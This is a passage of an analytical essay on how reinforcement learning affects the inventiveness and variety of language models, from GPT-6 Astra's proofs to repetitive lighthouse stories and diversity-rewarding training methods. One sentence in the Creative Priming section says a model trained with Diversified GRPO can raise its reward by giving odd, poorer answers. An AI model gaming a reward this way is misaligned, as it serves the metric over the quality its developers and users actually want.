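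A harness that preserves memory does not supply a game's rules, so Astra still had to infer them. With the Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. This is good evidence that a frontier system can form a working method for a game it has not seen, but weaker evidence of transformative generalisation, because success does not require the model to abandon a trained method that fails. Some of the games are public, so developers could have trained on similar ones. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

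### Two readings of the same record

Few people now doubt that heavily trained systems can produce correct new results, but what reinforcement learning contributed to them is a separate question. OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model combines years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In Epoch AI's tests, the model could also use a computer algebra system, delegate tasks to copies of itself and consult 476,000 mathematics papers. People had posed every problem, and Bloom had chosen the ones worth solving.

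The choice of problem can matter a lot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also proved one of the ten August results once people directed them to it. He argues that the barrier is often just asking the right question and letting the model work. People can also shape the solution. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Information Age reports that two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

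A sceptic can accept every verified proof and still hold the sharpening view, that pretraining supplied the techniques and reinforcement learning made the model reliable enough to combine them. If a proof takes 100 steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from about one in 38,000 to 37%. Astra's first proof of problem 126 cost $247, and at that price 38,000 attempts would cost more than $9 million. To a laboratory, the improvement would look like a new ability, even though the model could already make each step 90% of the time.

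The sceptic can also cite a mistaken claim from October 2025, when OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that GPT-5 had only found existing papers he had missed. His website had listed the problems as open because he knew of no solution. That mistake is less likely with the 68 conjectures, because mathematicians have studied most of them closely for decades, but parts of a solution may still be scattered across the literature.

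An optimist would point out that many of the techniques had been in print for years without experts combining them in the way that solved the problem. On this view, if choosing and arranging known tools doesn't count as a new method, little human mathematics does either. Nobody has shown a frontier base model producing such proofs in any number of attempts, so the claim that it already could is a guess. The Erdős benchmark also gave all five models the same problems, tools and budget. Astra led the others by two problems and solved both on every attempt, so its lead probably reflects a real difference between the models rather than chance.

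That difference could still come from better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both. The 2026 results rule out a low ceiling on what trained systems can achieve, as the optimist argues, and OMEGA's near-zero scores should not be read as a ceiling. But the 2026 results do not support the optimist's further claim that reinforcement learning gave these systems methods their base models lacked, because nobody outside the laboratories has seen how the base models perform.

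### An experiment to separate them

A developer could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by testing copies of one frontier model that differ only in that part of their training. All the copies would share the same pretraining and a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on using the tools and writing Lean. One would get no reinforcement learning and another the full programme. A third would get reinforcement learning on long software tasks but not on mathematics, because a model with no reinforcement learning might fail simply by losing track of a 72-hour session.

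Outside mathematicians would choose problems that were still open, and every copy of the model would get the same papers, tools and total budget. Mathematicians who didn't know which copy had written a proof would identify the proof's key idea. The developer could search for that idea in the failed attempts of the copy without reinforcement learning, and could give that copy the idea as a hint to see whether it could finish the proof.

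| Behaviour of the copy without reinforcement learning | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Proves the same results, given more attempts | Sceptic's |
| Proposes the key idea but cannot complete the proof | Mostly the sceptic's: training improved execution |
| Completes the proof from a hint but never proposes the idea | Optimist's: training helped to find the idea |
| Neither proposes the idea nor completes the proof from a hint | Optimist's, most strongly |

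If the third copy did as well as the fully trained one, the gain would have come from learning to work for a long time, not from practice in mathematics. One attempt at each of the 68 problems costs at most $20,400 per copy, so 100 attempts at each would cost at most about $2 million per copy. Even with that many attempts, 100 failures on a problem would be consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, and the judges might disagree about which idea was key.

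Researchers without access to a frontier model could run a smaller, stricter test of invention. They would choose a method, such as the substitution for de Moivre quintics, remove every text that uses it from an open pretraining dataset, and train a model on the rest. They would then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving equations that can't be solved by finding rational roots, starting with easier cases so that some attempts succeed. If the model came to use the substitution, it could not have learned it from a text. The filtering would have to be very thorough, since the same substitution appears under other names, and a failure might only mean that the model was too small.

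## Variety and creativity in what models write

A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and a program can check it. Stories and poems have no such check, and people who call language models uncreative can mean different things. Some mean that a model lacks variety, giving nearly the same answer every time. Others mean that its answers stay close to existing text. Those with the highest standard mean that it never writes anything original that readers also consider good.

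A model can do well on variety, distance from existing text or quality and badly on the others. One that picks at random among five clichés has some variety but no distance from existing text. One that prints random words is very far from existing text, but the quality is poor. A model that answers every request with the same excellent new story is original and good but has no variety. The Creativity Index, which NVIDIA applied to ProRL, measures only how far the wording is from existing text.

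Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Creative Priming*. They call a response creative if it is high-quality and differs from a reference set. They call a system creative if it reliably produces such responses that also differ from one another. They use the model's own usual answers as the reference set because nobody can compare a text with everything people have ever written.

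### Five equally good answers

Suppose a model can give five equally good answers to a prompt, A to E, which each earn a reward of 1, and one bad answer, which earns 0. It gives A 12% of the time, each of the other good answers 9.5%, and the bad answer 50%. A therefore makes up 24% of the good answers the model gives, and each of the others makes up 19%.

Suppose a prompt has five equally rewarded answers, including A, and one bad answer. Once the model stops giving the bad answer, it earns the same average reward whether it always gives A or uses all five, so the reward does not favour keeping the other four. A KL penalty does, because its optimum preserves the proportions of equally rewarded answers, but many RLVR runs use a tiny penalty or none.

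Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analysed what happens to such answers during training. In their model of GRPO, the probabilities of equally rewarded answers grow in proportion, so on average A still makes up 24% of the good answers at the end. This depends on how an update changes the probabilities. If each answer has its own adjustable score and the optimiser takes ordinary gradient steps, the more common answer's score increases more, as in the winner-take-all account of lost solutions. A's share of the good answers then rises from 24% to about 30% by the time the bad answer has fallen to 1%. Real networks share weights between answers, so neither calculation describes them exactly.

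Chance narrows the range of answers even when the average proportions stay fixed. Suppose answers A to E are equally good, and a group of four rollouts contains A twice, B once and a bad answer once. Each good rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and the bad one has −1.73. The update pushes A up twice and B once, but does not directly push up C, D or E. The next group may favour C, but nothing pulls the probabilities back to where they started.

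Geneticists call this process drift when it happens to gene variants that do not affect survival. In the simplest version, the model draws N good answers each round, and their proportions become its new probabilities. The chance that two of its answers differ is then multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each round.

| Samples per round | Chance that two answers differ: start | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
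|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

In this simple version, A has a 24% chance of being the last answer left, and each of the others has a 19% chance. A small head start helps only a little, so separate runs would often settle on different answers. A GRPO update changes the probabilities far less than one of these rounds does, so real drift is slower, but a training run may have thousands of updates.

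When the reward is either 1 or 0, GRPO stops updating on a prompt once every rollout gets a 1. But a reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, even tiny differences become full-sized advantages, and the model's output probabilities keep changing.

Other training methods behave differently in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis. STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, widens any lead one correct answer has over the others until it is almost the only answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, pulls the good answers towards equal probability, though sampling noise can still leave a few of them dominant.

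### When raters prefer the familiar

Variety can also shrink because the reward is higher for one kind of answer. Suppose A is the most familiar of the five, and human raters choose it over each of the others 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies A's probability relative to each of the others by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A's share of the good answers rises from 24% to 95%.

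Unlike drift, which arises from chance in sampling, the model concentrates on A here because doing so maximises the objective. Drawing more samples would not prevent this, and separate runs would all settle on the same answer. The remedy would be to change the ratings or the reward.

The 60% is only an illustration. The studies below measure how repetitive models are, but none measures how strongly raters prefer familiar text.

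### Repetition in finished models

The best-known early result on RLHF comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023). Kirk and colleagues compared models after SFT with models after RLHF, so they could attribute the difference to RLHF. According to Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, SFT maintained diversity and RLHF notably reduced it. The comparison cannot separate the effect of drift from that of a preference for the familiar, because RLHF can involve both.

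Stories written by finished models often share the same few words. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five short requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times per request. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

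Models from four developers share the same favourites, which is hard to explain by drift alone because independent drift should often lead to different ones. Shared training data or shared preferences are more likely causes. Ordinary fiction is not the source, since "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

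Hamilton and Mimno then searched the published training data of OLMo 3. The stories used after pretraining contained "Elias" 53 times per million words, more than in novels but far less than in the models' output. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. These percentages describe the texts used in each stage, not what the model wrote after it, so the study does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or any other stage on the repetition.

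Researchers could separate the effects of the training stages by giving the same five requests to OLMo 3 checkpoints saved after each stage. They could also use the preference data to test whether raters favoured lighthouse stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted the 11 words only in the accepted answer of each pair, and if the words were rarer in the rejected answers, that would be evidence of such a preference. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models towards safe material and away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, but they leave this to future work. They used small models to save money but observed similar stories from larger models in the same families.

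*Language Models are Lazy Poets* covers more models and more varied requests. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters write 1.13 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. They measured overlap by dividing the number of content words that two poems share by the number that appear in either. For example, two haiku about prison by models from different families begin "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". They share three of 19 content words, an overlap of 0.16, which is about the average for two haiku by the same model on the same subject. Couplets overlapped least, at 0.08.

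Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Depending on the model, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers a larger share of the rhymes.

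The same models also used rare rhymes. Even the one with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy rather than incapable. The study tested only the final instruction-tuned versions, so its results don't show which stage of training made them lazy.

### Converging solutions in mathematics

RLVR on mathematics uses no human raters, so it lets researchers test whether answers narrow even without raters' preference for familiar text. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with DAPO. They used no SFT, so the changes they measured came from reinforcement learning.

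The researchers periodically sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems during the 200 training steps. They used three measures of diversity from Kirk and colleagues: the share of distinct word sequences, how far pairs of answers imply or contradict each other, and the distance between the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). All three kinds of diversity fell steadily with both algorithms.

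The researchers also counted three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred across answers to the same problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. When they grouped the fragments into reasoning structures, 45% of training problems had at most two structures, compared with 22% of unseen problems. Training had therefore narrowed the model's answers to both sets of problems, but more so for the training problems.

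The difference is large enough to help detect which problems a developer used for training. For each problem, the detector samples 32 answers, counts the edits between each answer and its nearest neighbour, and averages the ten smallest counts. Across eight trained models, a training problem had a smaller average than an unseen one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewording the training problems barely changed the result in the one model tested, so that model had not simply learned responses to exact prompts. For the publicly released models, though, many of the unseen problems came from difficult competitions, so some of the difference may be due to difficulty rather than training.

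Some of this lost variety is harmless. Before fine-tuning, a model gets many problems wrong, and wrong answers vary more than correct ones. The diversity measures count both, so they would fall as fine-tuning removed wrong answers, even if the model kept every correct method it had. But the drop in pass@k at large k suggests that some correct methods disappear as well.

### Rewarding variety directly

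An obvious remedy is to make variety part of the objective. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose maximising

expected reward + λ(αH − βQ)

with an optional KL penalty. H is the entropy of the model's answers, which is highest when it gives all of them equally often. Q is the average similarity between two answers drawn from the model, counting only pairs in which both are correct. The constants λ, α and β set the weights. If A and B are rewordings of each other, entropy rewards the model for keeping both, while the similarity term favours replacing one of them with something different.

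The entropy term also raises the probability of wrong answers. Without the similarity term, and with a total entropy weight of ε, each wrong answer ends up exp(−1/ε) times as likely as each correct one. With ε at 0.1, that is about 0.000045, but if there are five correct answers and 100,000 wrong ones, the wrong ones together make up 48% of the model's output. The similarity term does not reward wrong answers, but too large a weight on it also reduces the advantage of correct answers over wrong ones. The support for the combined objective is mainly proofs that training converges to a stable mix of answers. In practice, the objective needs a similarity measure that distinguishes a new method from new wording.

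ExTra applies a related idea to mathematics. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give each correct answer a bonus of

1 − (its highest similarity to other answers to the same problem)

where the comparison uses embeddings of earlier answers and of others in the same group. A correct answer with a highest similarity of 0.95 gets a bonus of 0.05, and one with 0.60 gets 0.40. Wrong answers get none. The researchers add the bonus after GRPO has calculated its advantages, so a group of entirely correct answers still produces an update.

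Qwen3-1.7B was trained for 250 steps and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The full method also restarts some attempts at hard problems from a promising point in a failed answer.

| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| GRPO with the bonus | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Full ExTra | 52.0 | 73.2 |

All three runs used reinforcement learning, so the differences come from the added features. Making the bonus five times as large lowered the full method's pass@16 to 60.9. The full method also added about 328 seconds to each training step, roughly 200 of them for comparing answers by embedding.

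The gain may not come entirely from variety, because the bonus also lets the model learn from problems it always solves, which ordinary GRPO ignores. A run that gave correct answers a random bonus of the same average size would separate the two effects. The comparison also leaves out the model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether ExTra gains more than GRPO or loses less.

### Starting from a more varied model

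Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, tried to restore variety before reinforcement learning begins. They generated 12,000 training texts by switching token by token between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. The pretrained model supplied words where many continuations were plausible, and markers showed where its passages began and ended. They then used only supervised fine-tuning to train instruction-tuned models on these texts, so that a single model learned to write the markers and switch styles itself.

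The average distance between stories written for the same prompt was 0.31 for the original Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 for the new version. Three people compared sets of five stories from each version and found the new version's sets more creative in 70.3% of comparisons. Another language model scored all five models tested lower on coherence and relevance than before, but a separate reward model fitted to human preferences about writing scored four of the five higher.

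The researchers then used Qwen3 8B to test whether a more varied starting point helps reinforcement learning. They trained the original model and the CreativeInstruct version with GRPO on 12,000 problems from MATH and averaged the results over three runs.

| Starting model | MATH: before | MATH: after | AMC: before | AMC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| CreativeInstruct | 42.4 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 47.8 |

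On MATH, both models gained 3.5 points from reinforcement learning, so the lead did not change. On AMC, a set of competition problems outside the training data, the original model gained 0.6 points and the CreativeInstruct version gained 5.0. Sahu and colleagues attribute the larger gain to wider exploration during training.

That explanation may be right, but the experiment has no control that received the same amount of extra SFT on ordinary text. Qwen3 8B also does not fit the explanation neatly, because its stories were slightly less varied after CreativeInstruct on one of the two embedding measures, although they were more varied on most of the other measures. The starting score of 37% on MATH is surprisingly low, and the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have cut off many solutions. If so, a model that had learned to write shorter answers would have an advantage unrelated to creativity.

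### Training a second model to give ideas

Rewarding a model for a creative answer makes that answer more likely next time, and so less novel. Albalak and colleagues call this the creative paradox. They avoid it by training a separate model to write a short piece of advice, or primer, for each request. A second model, which stays unchanged, reads the primer and writes the answer. When the request was to describe the first thing a time traveller notices, one primer was to focus on a single object that should not exist in that era.

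The primer model's GRPO reward is the product of several scores, which measure the quality of the answers, how far they are from the second model's usual answers and from one another, and whether the primers themselves are specific and varied. Because the scores are multiplied, a primer that leads to unusual but bad answers gets a low reward.

Both models were versions of Qwen3-8B. The researchers compared their method with two others that reward the answering model directly, Diversified GRPO and DARLING. They generated 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. A language model scored quality out of 100, and a classifier grouped answers with essentially the same content. The last column shows the number of groups left after the researchers removed poor answers and those too close to the original model's.

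| Training | Quality | Distinct groups | Distinct groups after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative Priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Priming lowered quality by nearly five points and required generating an extra text before every answer. Part of the variety comes from changing the prompt each time, since the 64 answers used 64 primers. That part seems small, because an untrained primer model raised the number of distinct groups only from 18.1 to 20.0.

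Diversified GRPO did not improve steadily with more rollouts. When the researchers raised rollouts from 8 to 64, quality fell to 69.1 and the number of distinct groups fell to 24.5. More rollouts reduce sampling noise, but they cannot correct a reward that a model can raise by giving odd answers.

The trained primers also worked with four commercial models that were not used in the training. They increased the number of distinct responses by a factor of 4.5 to 10, and quality rose slightly. This is the best evidence here about frontier systems, and it agrees with the poetry study. Finished models can still write a wide range of things, but they seldom do unless something in the prompt leads them to.

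### Does less variety mean less creativity?

The lighthouse stories show that text can be unlike existing writing without being varied. The stories are very similar to one another, but a hero called Elias is rare in published novels, so in this small respect they differ from human fiction. Someone who asks for one story may find it fresh, and the repetition becomes obvious only to someone who reads many, such as a teacher or a magazine editor.

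A narrower model can also be the better choice for a single answer. Suppose one model always writes stories that readers rate 7 out of 10, and another writes stories rated 4, 6 or 9 with equal probability. The second averages 6.3, and its variety helps only if someone can ask for several stories and recognise the best. The best of three stories from the second model averages 8.0, while the first model's best is still a 7.

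More varied answers may also differ only in phrasing. When Hu and colleagues based the novelty bonus on unusual four-word sequences, pass@16 was 68.2, compared with 73.2 when they used embeddings, although pass@1 was only one point lower. Diversified GRPO produced nearly twice as many distinct groups of answers as the untrained model, but most of its answers were too poor or too familiar to pass the filter.

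Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that variety matters most on unfamiliar problems, because a model with only one approach is stuck when that approach fails. The AMC result fits this argument, as does the return of backtracking when researchers added a novelty bonus to puzzle training, but in both cases the gain on hard mathematics was small or uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's new proofs show that a model can still produce original results after extensive reinforcement learning, even if the training narrows its usual answers.

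A program can check a thousand attempts at one of those proofs and keep the one that works, but choosing the best of a thousand stories takes a reader whose judgement others share. In the CreativeInstruct study, the three raters largely agreed on which set of stories was more creative, but they agreed on which was better written less often than they would have by chance.
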